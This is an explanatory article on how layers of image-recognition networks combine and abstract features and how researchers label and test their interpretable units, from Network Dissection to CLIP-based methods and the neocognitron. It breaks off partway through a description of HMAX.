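# How layers of vision networks combine and abstract features, and how their interpretable units are found and tested

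## Layers, units and the two things a layer can do to features

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Given a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, the example network in LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gives "Samoyed" a score of 16, "papillon" 5.7 and "white wolf" 0.4. The network gets from pixels to scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and training sets the values inside them. During training, an automatic procedure uses many labelled pictures to shift each adjustable number in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody programs a layer to detect eyes or wheels, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what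 its layers detect.

Two Samoyeds in different poses can differ greatly pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds can look almost identical. A good classifier has to ignore the large difference and react to the small one, which LeCun and colleagues call the selectivity–invariance dilemma. A feature is a property of an image that part of a network responds to. A layer can help with the dilemma by combining several features into a more specific one, or by responding alike to different versions of the same thing.

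### What a convolutional layer computes

Most of the evidence about what single parts of a vision network do comes from convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s. A convolutional layer applies small grids of learned weights, called filters, to the picture. It lays a filter over one patch, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds another learned number, the bias. It then moves the filter along and repeats the sum until it has covered the whole picture, an operation called convolution.

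Suppose a 3×3 filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column, with a bias of zero. The sum is 3 for a patch that is bright (1) only in its right column and −3 for a patch that is bright only in its left column. For an evenly bright patch, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. The layer then passes each sum through a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is therefore 3 for the edge with its bright side on the right and 0 for the other two patches.

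The results form a grid called an activation map, with one number for each position. The filter uses the same weights at every position because, as LeCun and colleagues explain, a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere in it. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. Each map is a channel, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. A filter in a later layer spans all the channels of the layer beneath it, so it can draw on many features. For example, a 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, plus its bias. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel together with the filter that produces it. In a fully connected layer, where every output draws on every input and there are no maps, a unit is a single neuron.

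Many networks also contain pooling layers, which divide each map into blocks, commonly 2×2, and reduce each block to one number, its largest value in max pooling or its mean in average pooling. If a block in an edge detector's map holds 0, 3, 0 and 0, max pooling outputs 3, and it would still output 3 if the edge moved one cell within the block. Moving the edge into the next block does change the result, so one pooling step tolerates only small shifts.

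The receptive field of a value in a map is the part of the picture that can affect it. In a first 3×3 layer, it is 3 pixels wide. Each value in a second 3×3 layer depends on a 3×3 patch of the first layer's maps, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide. A third such layer widens it to 7 pixels, or to 10 if there is a 2×2 pooling step between the second and third layers.

VGG and ResNet, two network families that recur throughout this literature, follow the same broad plan. Their filters are mostly 3×3, according to *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), and the number of filters doubles when the side of the map halves. VGG shrinks its maps by pooling and ends with three fully connected layers, while ResNet shrinks them mainly by moving the filter two cells at a time instead of one and ends with a single fully connected layer. A late convolutional layer in either family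 therefore has a wide view and many channels even before training. This matters when comparing early and late layers, because a unit with a view 5 pixels wide could hardly detect a whole dog, however well it was trained.

### Transformers and skip connections

Since about 2020, the vision transformer has replaced the convolutional network in many uses. It cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate two operations. An attention step adds to each patch's list a weighted mixture of all the patches' lists, with weights that depend on the picture. A small fully connected network then processes each list separately, using the same weights for every patch. A unit here is one neuron of that fully connected network. Each patch can receive information from the whole picture from the first attention step, so the receptive field does not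 have to grow layer by layer. The standard design keeps the number of patches and the length of their lists the same in every layer.

Transformers and ResNets both use skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. In a ResNet, each skip connection usually bypasses two or three layers. If the input is x and the layer computes F(x), the next stage receives x + F(x). For example, if a channel has the value 2.0 and the layer computes 0.5 for it, the channel's new value is 2.5. A layer with a skip connection can therefore make a small correction and leave the rest of its input unchanged, whereas a layer without one has to reproduce in its output any information that later layers still need.

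The addition also ties channels together across layers, because channel 17 of the output includes whatever was in channel 17 of the input. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) reports that some units in a 34-layer ResNet are inactive in the classification task. It speculates that this sharing of channels is the cause, but leaves testing that to future work.

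### Layer position, network depth and width

Three quantities are easy to confuse, and a small network is enough to separate them:

picture → layer 1 (64 units) → layer 2 (128 units) → layer 3 (256 units) → layer 4 (512 units) → scores

A layer's position is its place in the sequence of layers, so layer 3 has position 3. Network depth is the total number of layers, here 4. A layer's width is its number of units, which is 256 for layer 3. If an engineer adds four more layers before the scores, the depth doubles and layer 3 keeps its position, though it is now less than halfway through the network instead of three quarters of the way. If the engineer triples the number of filters in layer 3, only that layer's width changes.

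Experiments seldom vary width and depth separately. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested width on AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, by increasing its fifth layer from 256 units to 768. It also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, so the depth changed as well.

Many authors use "depth" for both a layer's position in a network and the network's total number of layers. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) treats the two separately for deep linear networks, which have no rectifiers and so allow exact solutions. One theorem describes how abstraction, as the paper measures it, changes from layer to layer within a single network. A second result shows that abstraction in the last layer rises with each layer added to the network, provided that the training targets are more abstract than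 the inputs. The second result does not follow simply from finding that late layers are more abstract than early ones.

### Fusion and abstraction in numbers

Imagine a layer with one unit for wheels and one for car windows, each with an activation between 0 and 1. A unit in the next layer adds the two, subtracts a threshold of 1 (in other words, has a bias of −1) and applies the rectifier:

car = max(0, wheel + window − 1)

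A clear wheel at 0.9 with no window gives max(0, 0.9 − 1) = 0. A clear window at 0.8 with no wheel also gives 0. Together they give 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The unit performs feature fusion, meaning that it combines several lower-level features and responds only when they occur together.

A second unit takes the larger of two activations, one for a dog's head facing left and one for a dog's head facing right:

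dog = max(left, right)

When the input for a left-facing dog head is 0.9, the unit outputs 0.9. It outputs the same value when the input for a right-facing head is 0.9, so the output doesn't show which way the dog was facing. In feature abstraction, a unit responds the same way to different versions of a thing, which removes that detail and keeps a more general attribute.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces the connections inside InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, and describes examples of both cases. A car unit in one of the middle-to-late layers responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Elsewhere, two mirrored pathways run over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, and later units respond to heads facing either way. These later units do so without taking a maximum because, as Olah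 and colleagues describe it, every unit in the network is a weighted sum followed by a rectifier, the same operation that detects the car.

The same operation can do either job, depending on its threshold. The table gives the value of max(0, a + b − threshold) when the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1.

| Features present | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
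| One of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The unit needs both features when the threshold is 1, but either one is enough when the threshold is 0. At 0, it responds twice as strongly to both features as to one, unlike a true maximum, but this hardly matters for the dog unit because one dog's head never faces left and right at once. At 0.5, the unit responds to one feature and three times as strongly to both, and at 0.9 the ratio is eleven to one. There is no sharp boundary between abstraction and fusion. The weights matter as much as the threshold. If the threshold stays at 1 but both weights double, a single feature is again enough. Even with the original weights, a single very strong feature is enough, because a rectifier sets no upper limit on activation. For example, a wheel activation of 1.5 would activate the car unit without a window.

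A unit with more inputs has more possible steps between fusion and abstraction. *Binary Multi Channel Morphological Neural Network* (2022) describes the two extremes for black-and-white images: thresholding a sum of n inputs at n gives their intersection, and thresholding it at 1 gives their union. With five inputs, a threshold of 3 requires at least three of them to be active, which is part fusion and part abstraction.

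Ordinary training can find settings at both ends of this range. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with 16 hidden units on logical formulas with true-or-false inputs. Among the first-layer units that push the answer towards "true", the average bias was −0.61 where the formula required several inputs together and 0.0079, close to zero, where any one input sufficed. These networks were small and weren't trained on images, so the result doesn't show that training does the same in vision networks.

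In another experiment, Adler and colleagues gave a network eight pairs of inputs and asked whether every pair contained at least one "true". They expected first-layer units that respond to either member of a pair. Most of the units instead detected that both members were absent, and pushed the answer towards "false". Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola (2014), in *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images*, describe the same method of computing "either or both" as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which gives 0 for neither feature and exactly 1 for one or both. The rectified unit is active only when both features are absent, and its output is then subtracted from 1. A unit's incoming weights alone may therefore not reveal what it contributes, and it is necessary to see how the next layer uses its output.

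A layer can contain both kinds of unit. Rasmus and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from small image patches, and traced one first-layer unit that was selective for orientation, fineness of pattern and colour. It fed several second-layer units, including one that was selective for colour regardless of orientation and another that was selective for orientation regardless of colour. A single unit can also do both things. With a collar detector added to the dog example, the unit max(0, left + right + collar − 1) responds to a collared dog facing either way, but not to a dog or a collar alone.

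### Other names for the pair

Few authors use the terms "fusion" and "abstraction". LeCun and colleagues write about selectivity and invariance, Rasmus and colleagues about coincidence detection and pooling, and Olah and colleagues about "unioning over cases". Others use "conjunction" and "union", or "AND" and "OR". *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) describes the layers of HMAX, a computer model of the visual cortex, as AND operations followed by OR operations. This scheme was inspired by the simple and complex cells in the cat's brain.

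The terms do not match perfectly. Invariance is a property of a response, however that response was produced. If a first-layer unit detects a broad, smooth patch of colour, its response will barely change when the picture shifts by a few pixels, even though no layer has pooled anything. "Union" does not exactly describe the dog-head units either. The left and right pathways inhibit each other in the layers before the final units, so those units respond best to one orientation without the other, which is closer to "exactly one of the two" than to "either".

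In engineering, "feature fusion" is also an established term for merging whole activation maps from different layers of a network, or from different sensors such as a camera and a radar. *Convolutional Fusion Networks for Image Classification* uses "fusion" in this sense in its title. The fusion of wheel and window is different because it happens inside a single unit.

The worked examples leave out most of what is hard to establish in a trained network. Their filters have two or three weights, while a real filter has hundreds, so measurements are needed to find out which layers mostly combine features and which mostly abstract from them. The examples also start with a unit already named "wheel", which skips the question of what makes a unit interpretable enough to name. That question arises because one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and because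 a network may store more features than it has units (superposition). Finally, the examples have a fixed size. A deeper network, or one with wider layers, has more units, but not necessarily more interpretable ones.

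## How a unit is matched to a human concept

To name a unit in a trained network, researchers have to compare what activates it with what people recognise in the same pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later methods extend or challenge. It treats the parts of a picture where a unit is active as a rough outline, and labels the unit with the concept whose outline fits those parts best.

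### Outlines, thresholds and overlap

The outlines come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image sets. People drew most of the outlines of objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and dropped labels with fewer than ten samples, which left 1,197 concepts. The number of sample images per concept varies widely, averaging 59,250 for colours, 491 for objects and 38 for scenes.

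For each unit, the method records the activation maps for all the Broden images and finds the activation level that only 0.5% of the values exceed. Because each unit has its own level, all units count as active in about the same share of positions, whether their activations are generally weak or strong.

A late layer's map is much coarser than the picture, perhaps only 13 cells wide, but it has to line up with an outline drawn in pixels. The method therefore places each cell's value at the centre of that cell's receptive field and enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. Every pixel that reaches the unit's threshold then counts as active.

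The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region and the concept's outline:

IoU = (pixels that are active and show the concept) ÷ (pixels that are active, show the concept, or both)

The method adds up the pixels across all images before dividing. It skips images with no labels in the relevant category, so that texture images, which have no outlined cars, don't lower a unit's score for cars.

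Suppose a unit is active on 50 pixels in the whole collection, 80 pixels show wheels, and 20 pixels fall in both groups. The union is 50 + 80 − 20 = 110 pixels, so the IoU is 20/110, or 0.18. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, a very low threshold. If the unit is active on 100 pixels and wheels cover another 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is 0.042. Such a unit is inactive on 92% of the wheel pixels, and 92% of the pixels where it is active show no wheel.

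Even so, few units would pass by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Bau and colleagues also found 80% fewer concepts when they randomly mixed the units of one layer.

The threshold also limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit's whole active region, 0.5% of the pixels, lies inside it, the IoU is 0.5/5 = 0.1. If the concept covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, the IoU of such a unit is below the 0.04 cut-off. This could rule out a perfect detector of a very common colour, since every pixel is given one of only eleven colour names. The cut-off is a convention, and changing it changes the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues report that it doesn't change how networks rank, so their counts are safer for comparing networks than for judging how much of any one network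 people can understand.

When a unit matches several concepts, the method keeps only the best match. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit, so ten units that all match "dog" add one to the count.

### What human raters made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels given to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk had written short descriptions of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters agreed that its description fitted. Another group then saw 15 images per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the raters saw human and automatic labels in random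 order and did not know which were which.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units, by human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The percentages exclude the units that people could not describe, 39 in the first layer and 62 in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. Some disagreements are mild, as when people wrote "horizontal lines" for a fourth-layer unit and the method chose "crosswalk". Even so, the two labels would lead to different conclusions about whether the layer detects simple patterns or objects.

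The method's design limits it in three ways. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit scores badly if it detects something missing from Broden, however clear its function is. The method also leaves out 99.5% of each unit's activations. Finally, it assigns each unit a single concept, although a unit may well respond to a combination of concepts.

### Formulas instead of single concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) matches a unit to a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", instead of a single concept. The search scores each concept against the unit and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats. The method is a beam search, since there are far too many formulas to try them all.

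In the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05, although the unit detects several kinds of sports fields. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields, matches the unit better, with an IoU of 0.17.

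Part of the increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the shorter ones. A long list of ORs is also ambiguous, since it may describe either feature abstraction or a polysemantic unit, which responds to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

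Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words are clearly related, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas that make sense only to someone looking at the pictures. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. Most of the meaningful units therefore look more like abstraction than fusion, though only at their strongest activations and in this one layer.

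Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a unit detects white cars. If neither "white" nor "car" is among the ten best single concepts, because each covers so much else, the search never tries "white AND car". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that is certain to find the best formula of a given length. It computes an upper limit on the score each partial formula could still reach and discards partial formulas that can't lead to the best one. Where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the earlier beam-search formulas were not the best available. The formulas still draw on a fixed list of concepts, so better search doesn't help when a concept is missing from the list.

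### The activations below the threshold

The next layer receives a unit's weak activations as well as its strong ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a three-concept formula to describe each range. It mainly studied the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet.

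The search often gave the weakest range formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same kind of formula appeared in every range when the network was untrained, so La Rosa and colleagues treat these formulas as default labels, which the search produces when there is nothing to find. In the trained network, 93% of the weakest ranges had default labels, compared with 37% of the second-weakest and none of the strongest.

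Yet the weakest activation range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest. Weak activations cover a large area, and so does a union of common colours, so the two overlap heavily even if the unit hasn't learned to detect those colours. IoU scores are therefore hard to compare between regions of very different sizes. An untrained network is a useful control because it shows what score to expect from a meaningless label.

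La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units and called a unit polysemantic if the labels of its five activation ranges were unrelated. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations. Unit 368, for instance, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The other 15% or so responded to related things at every strength. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective, and default labels in the weak ranges probably account for some of the increase.

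### Labels without a list of outlines

Labeling every pixel is slow, which limits the number of concepts in Broden. MILAN, a method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), describes each unit in free-form text instead of choosing from a fixed list. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions marked. For each unit, three people described what the marked regions had in common. The researchers then trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions.

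A captioning model tends towards safe phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN counters this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

log p(d given the regions) − 0.2 × log p(d)

where p(d) is the probability that people would use the description for any unit at all. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 overall, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.70 and −1.14, so the more specific phrase wins although it is slightly less probable for these regions.

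On networks left out of its training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for text similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and at most 0.03 for compositional formulas. But MILAN also misidentified brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) attributes such inconsistency to the small set of human descriptions.

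*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, so it needs neither outlines nor human descriptions of units. CLIP scores each test image against each candidate word, and the method picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. To add a concept, a user only has to add a word to the list. *CoSy* (2024) ran the method with the 20,000 most common English words plus the labels of the image set.

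CLIP-Dissect's longer list of concepts helps with late layers, where it produced labels such as "graduating" and "nursery", but it also admits vaguer words. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, labelled units in a 50-layer ResNet 100 times, each time with a new sample of test images from the same pool. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection had missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the unit's activity. CLIP-Dissect judges the picture as a whole, so when a dog and a lawn appear together, it has less information about which one the unit responds to.

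### Concept induction and new images

All these methods choose the best label available, even when none fits well. A fairer test is to gather new pictures of the proposed concept and see whether they activate the unit. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler built this step into the labelling procedure in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (2025). They trained a ResNet on each of five sets of scenes, with 10, 10, 10, 30 and 50 categories, and studied 64 units in a fully connected layer each time.

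In one study, researchers collected the images that activated each unit to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program then used concept induction, searching a concept hierarchy derived from Wikipedia for a description that fit the first group and not the second. The researchers downloaded 100 pictures for each proposed label. The unit had to respond to at least 80% of the first 80 pictures. They used the remaining 20 for a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the activations to check whether the label's own pictures tend to activate the unit more strongly than pictures of other labels.

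The procedure confirmed labels for 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 of the 64 units on the five scene sets, less than a third in every case. With 50 categories, only 8 units reached the final test, and 7 of them passed.

A unit can also be confirmed even if it responds to many pictures of other things, because the test requires only a higher response to pictures of its concept. In the first scene set, the confirmed "Oven" unit responded to every oven picture, but also to 74% of the other pictures. A confirmed "Mountain" unit in the second set responded to 100% of the mountain pictures and 91% of the others. Some units were much more selective. One labelled "Dormer", a window that projects from a sloping roof, responded to 90% of the dormer pictures and 18% of the rest.

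Counting labels by unit also hides repetition. In the second scene set, 10 of the 17 confirmed labels are "Mountain", so there are only 8 different labels. Snowy mountains were the only outdoor scene among the ten categories in that set. A network trained on it could do well by separating outdoors from indoors, and its "Mountain" units may partly reflect that distinction.

The experiment on the first scene set repeated an earlier study with the same images and network design. Unit 22 was labeled "Skyscraper" in the earlier study but "Bus and Autobus" in the retrained network. Akkamahadevi and colleagues point to randomness in training and to the method's sensitivity to small changes in activation, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. Because training starts from random weights, unit 22 in one network need not correspond to unit 22 in another, and both labels could be correct.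 A label therefore applies only to the trained network in which it was found.

### Which measures survive a sanity check

Researchers have judged labels by so many different measures that their results are hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) applied the same tests to 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They begin with an imaginary unit that responds only to pets. Of six pictures, it is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

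| Proposed label | Share of active pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct label for a unit is "pet", recall scores the broader label "animal" just as high, and precision does the same for the narrower labels "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

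Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests, which they ran on real units in vision and language networks and on simulated ideal units. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the correct concept labels. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random wrong ones. A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score, and a measure passed if it did so for more than 90% of the units in every test. IoU fell for 94% of the real units in the missing-labels test and 99.8% in the extra-labels test. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test.

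Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve all passed. Recall, precision and accuracy failed, as did AUC, which measures how well scores rank members of a group above non-members. AUC fails whether the concept predicts the activations or the reverse. The score that CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its labels passed only with some settings.

Rare concepts explain most of the failures. If one picture in a thousand shows a concept, a label that fits no picture is still 99.9% accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them doesn't prove that a measure is sound. On units whose function is known, such as final-layer units that stand for a class, correlation best separated right labels from wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1-score reached 0.81, and recall 0.67.

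These results support the measure behind Network Dissection, though not its 0.04 cut-off or its 0.5% threshold. They count against the human check, because raters who see only the most active patches can judge recall but can't tell when a label is too broad. Tests on computer-generated pictures have the opposite weakness. *CoSy* generates pictures from a label and compares the unit's response to them with its response to a control set of ordinary pictures. On a 50-layer ResNet, it gave MILAN an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and CLIP-Dissect 0.95. It doesn't check which of the ordinary pictures also fit the label, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour narrow labels. Generated dogs would activate the imaginary pets unit as well as generated pets would, so "dog" would score about as high as "pet". MILAN's poor score probably still reflects a real weakness, since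 its labels included "nothing" and "similar patterns".

Even with a sound measure, a score is less certain when it is computed from fewer images. Yan and colleagues calculated how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU, the bound depends only on the number of images that activate the unit or show the concept. With 1,000 such images, the IoU for a single concept is within about 0.043 of its true value with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound for scores computed image by image, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels. Still, the margin is slightly larger than Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, and the average scene category in Broden has only 38 images.

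### Which methods give the best labels

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods by correlation across both strong and weak activations. They first did this automatically, using SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images fit each label. They then paid raters to check 1,000 unit-label pairs from the five best methods that use a single label per unit. They cut the cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and using a statistical method to combine the ratings.

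| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | Vision transformer, automatic | Human raters, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | not tested |
| Compositional explanations (three concepts) | 0.14 | 0.05 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The best method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", so it can represent combinations. It fits the weights to the whole range of activations, so it also accounts for weak ones. The table shows a version limited to one concept. In the paper's own tests, the full version reached a correlation of about 0.4, twice that of earlier methods.

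The ranking warrants some caution. Oikarinen and Weng, two of the researchers behind the comparison, also devised the two leading methods, and the top method uses SigLIP, which did the automatic scoring. That method still came first on both networks when ranked using the human ratings without SigLIP's estimates. The units came from late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes include many animal species that Broden lacks. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes. Network Dissection also relies on location information, which these transformer units don't provide.

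In the human study, two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific. The language models date from 2024, and current ones might do better.

Even the best single labels fit loosely. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in a unit's activity, and one of 0.4 for 16%. Errors by the raters lower the human scores somewhat, but the labels still leave most of the variation in these units' activity unexplained.

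Recent work tries to make labels more precise by also using images that don't activate the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that these contrastive examples improved labels in four labelling methods, including CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. Part of the improvement came from better candidate labels. Adding candidates written by an image-text model that was given only the activating images raised the units' response to pictures generated from their labels by 8% on average. The gain was smaller when measured by the correlation between activations and CLIP's ratings of held-out images, which is the measure closest to those that passed the sanity checks.

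## The view that layers assemble simple features into general ones

A label describes what activates a unit, but not how earlier layers produce that response. The oldest explanation is that a network builds its features in stages. In this account, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine edges into shapes, shapes into parts and parts into objects. Features also become more abstract as they are combined, so later units respond to the same thing over a wider range of positions, sizes and poses. The idea comes from research on cats' brains, and engineers built it into artificial networks decades before anyone could look for it in a network trained on photographs.

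### Simple and complex cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 as simple. A simple cell has regions where light excites it and neighbouring regions where light inhibits it, with straight boundaries between them. Mapping these regions with small spots of light predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. Many simple cells responded best to a narrow slit of light that just filled the excitatory region. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Lighting all the regions at once had little effect, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled out. The 3×3 edge filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 is a crude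 version of a simple cell.

The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots of light had little effect on them, or produced mixed responses that did not help predict their responses to other stimuli. They responded to lines and edges at a particular orientation, but the line's position in the receptive field mattered much less than it did for simple cells.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-step scheme to explain simple and complex cells. The lateral geniculate body, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, contains cells that respond to small round spots. In the first step, which is fusion, a simple cell would receive input from several of these cells whose spots lie in a row, so it would respond best to a line along that row. In the second step, which is abstraction, a complex cell would receive input from several simple cells that share an orientation but have staggered positions, so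 that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of them. Hubel and Wiesel describe complex cells as responding to "the abstraction which we call orientation". They also speculated that complex cells might feed a higher cell that responds to a whole form wherever it appears, so the brain would not need thousands of cells for each form.

Hubel and Wiesel inferred the scheme from cells' responses, since they couldn't trace which cortical cells sent signals to which others. They called their diagrams tentative and warned against reading them literally. The division between simple and complex cells was also uncertain, because they had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and thought that some might prove complex on closer study. Later experiments found direct connections from the geniculate body to complex cells, which the scheme doesn't include. Fukushima (1980),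 in *Neocognitron*, accepted that the scheme "does not hold in its original form" but still took it to describe the main flow of information.

### The neocognitron and HMAX

Fukushima's neocognitron is a computer model that alternates two kinds of layer. Cells in an S-layer match a pattern, like simple cells, and cells in a C-layer tolerate small shifts, like complex cells. Each layer consists of planes, and all the cells in a plane have the same input weights at different positions, as in a channel of a modern convolutional layer. Learning changes only the input weights of the S-cells. A C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood of the corresponding plane responds strongly.

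Fukushima illustrates the process with the letter "A". Three planes in the first S-layer detect the pointed top and the two places where the crossbar meets a sloping stroke. The C-cells that follow still respond if a feature shifts slightly. An S-cell in the next stage responds when all three features appear in roughly the right arrangement. An inhibitory cell suppresses the S-cell if there are also features that don't belong to an "A", such as stray line ends. In the last stage, one C-cell responds to an "A" anywhere in the picture.

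Tolerance to shifts has to build up gradually. Fukushima (2007) explains that if a single stage accepted large shifts, the network might classify a jumble of the three features as an "A". Because the layers alternate, each stage checks the arrangement of the features before the next one allows more movement.

The simulated network had a 16×16 input and three pairs of S- and C-layers, with 24 planes in each layer. Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4 at random positions, 20 times each, without labels. Each digit came to activate a single cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit. The cell still responded when the digit was shifted or slightly changed in shape or size. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen settings and a careful order of presentation. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes were too few, but his computer didn't have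 enough memory to test more.

HMAX, published in 1999, reduces the same scheme to two formulas. One describes a template match and the other a maximum:

s = exp(−[(c₁ − w₁)² + (c₂ − w₂)² + …] ÷ 2σ²)

c = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

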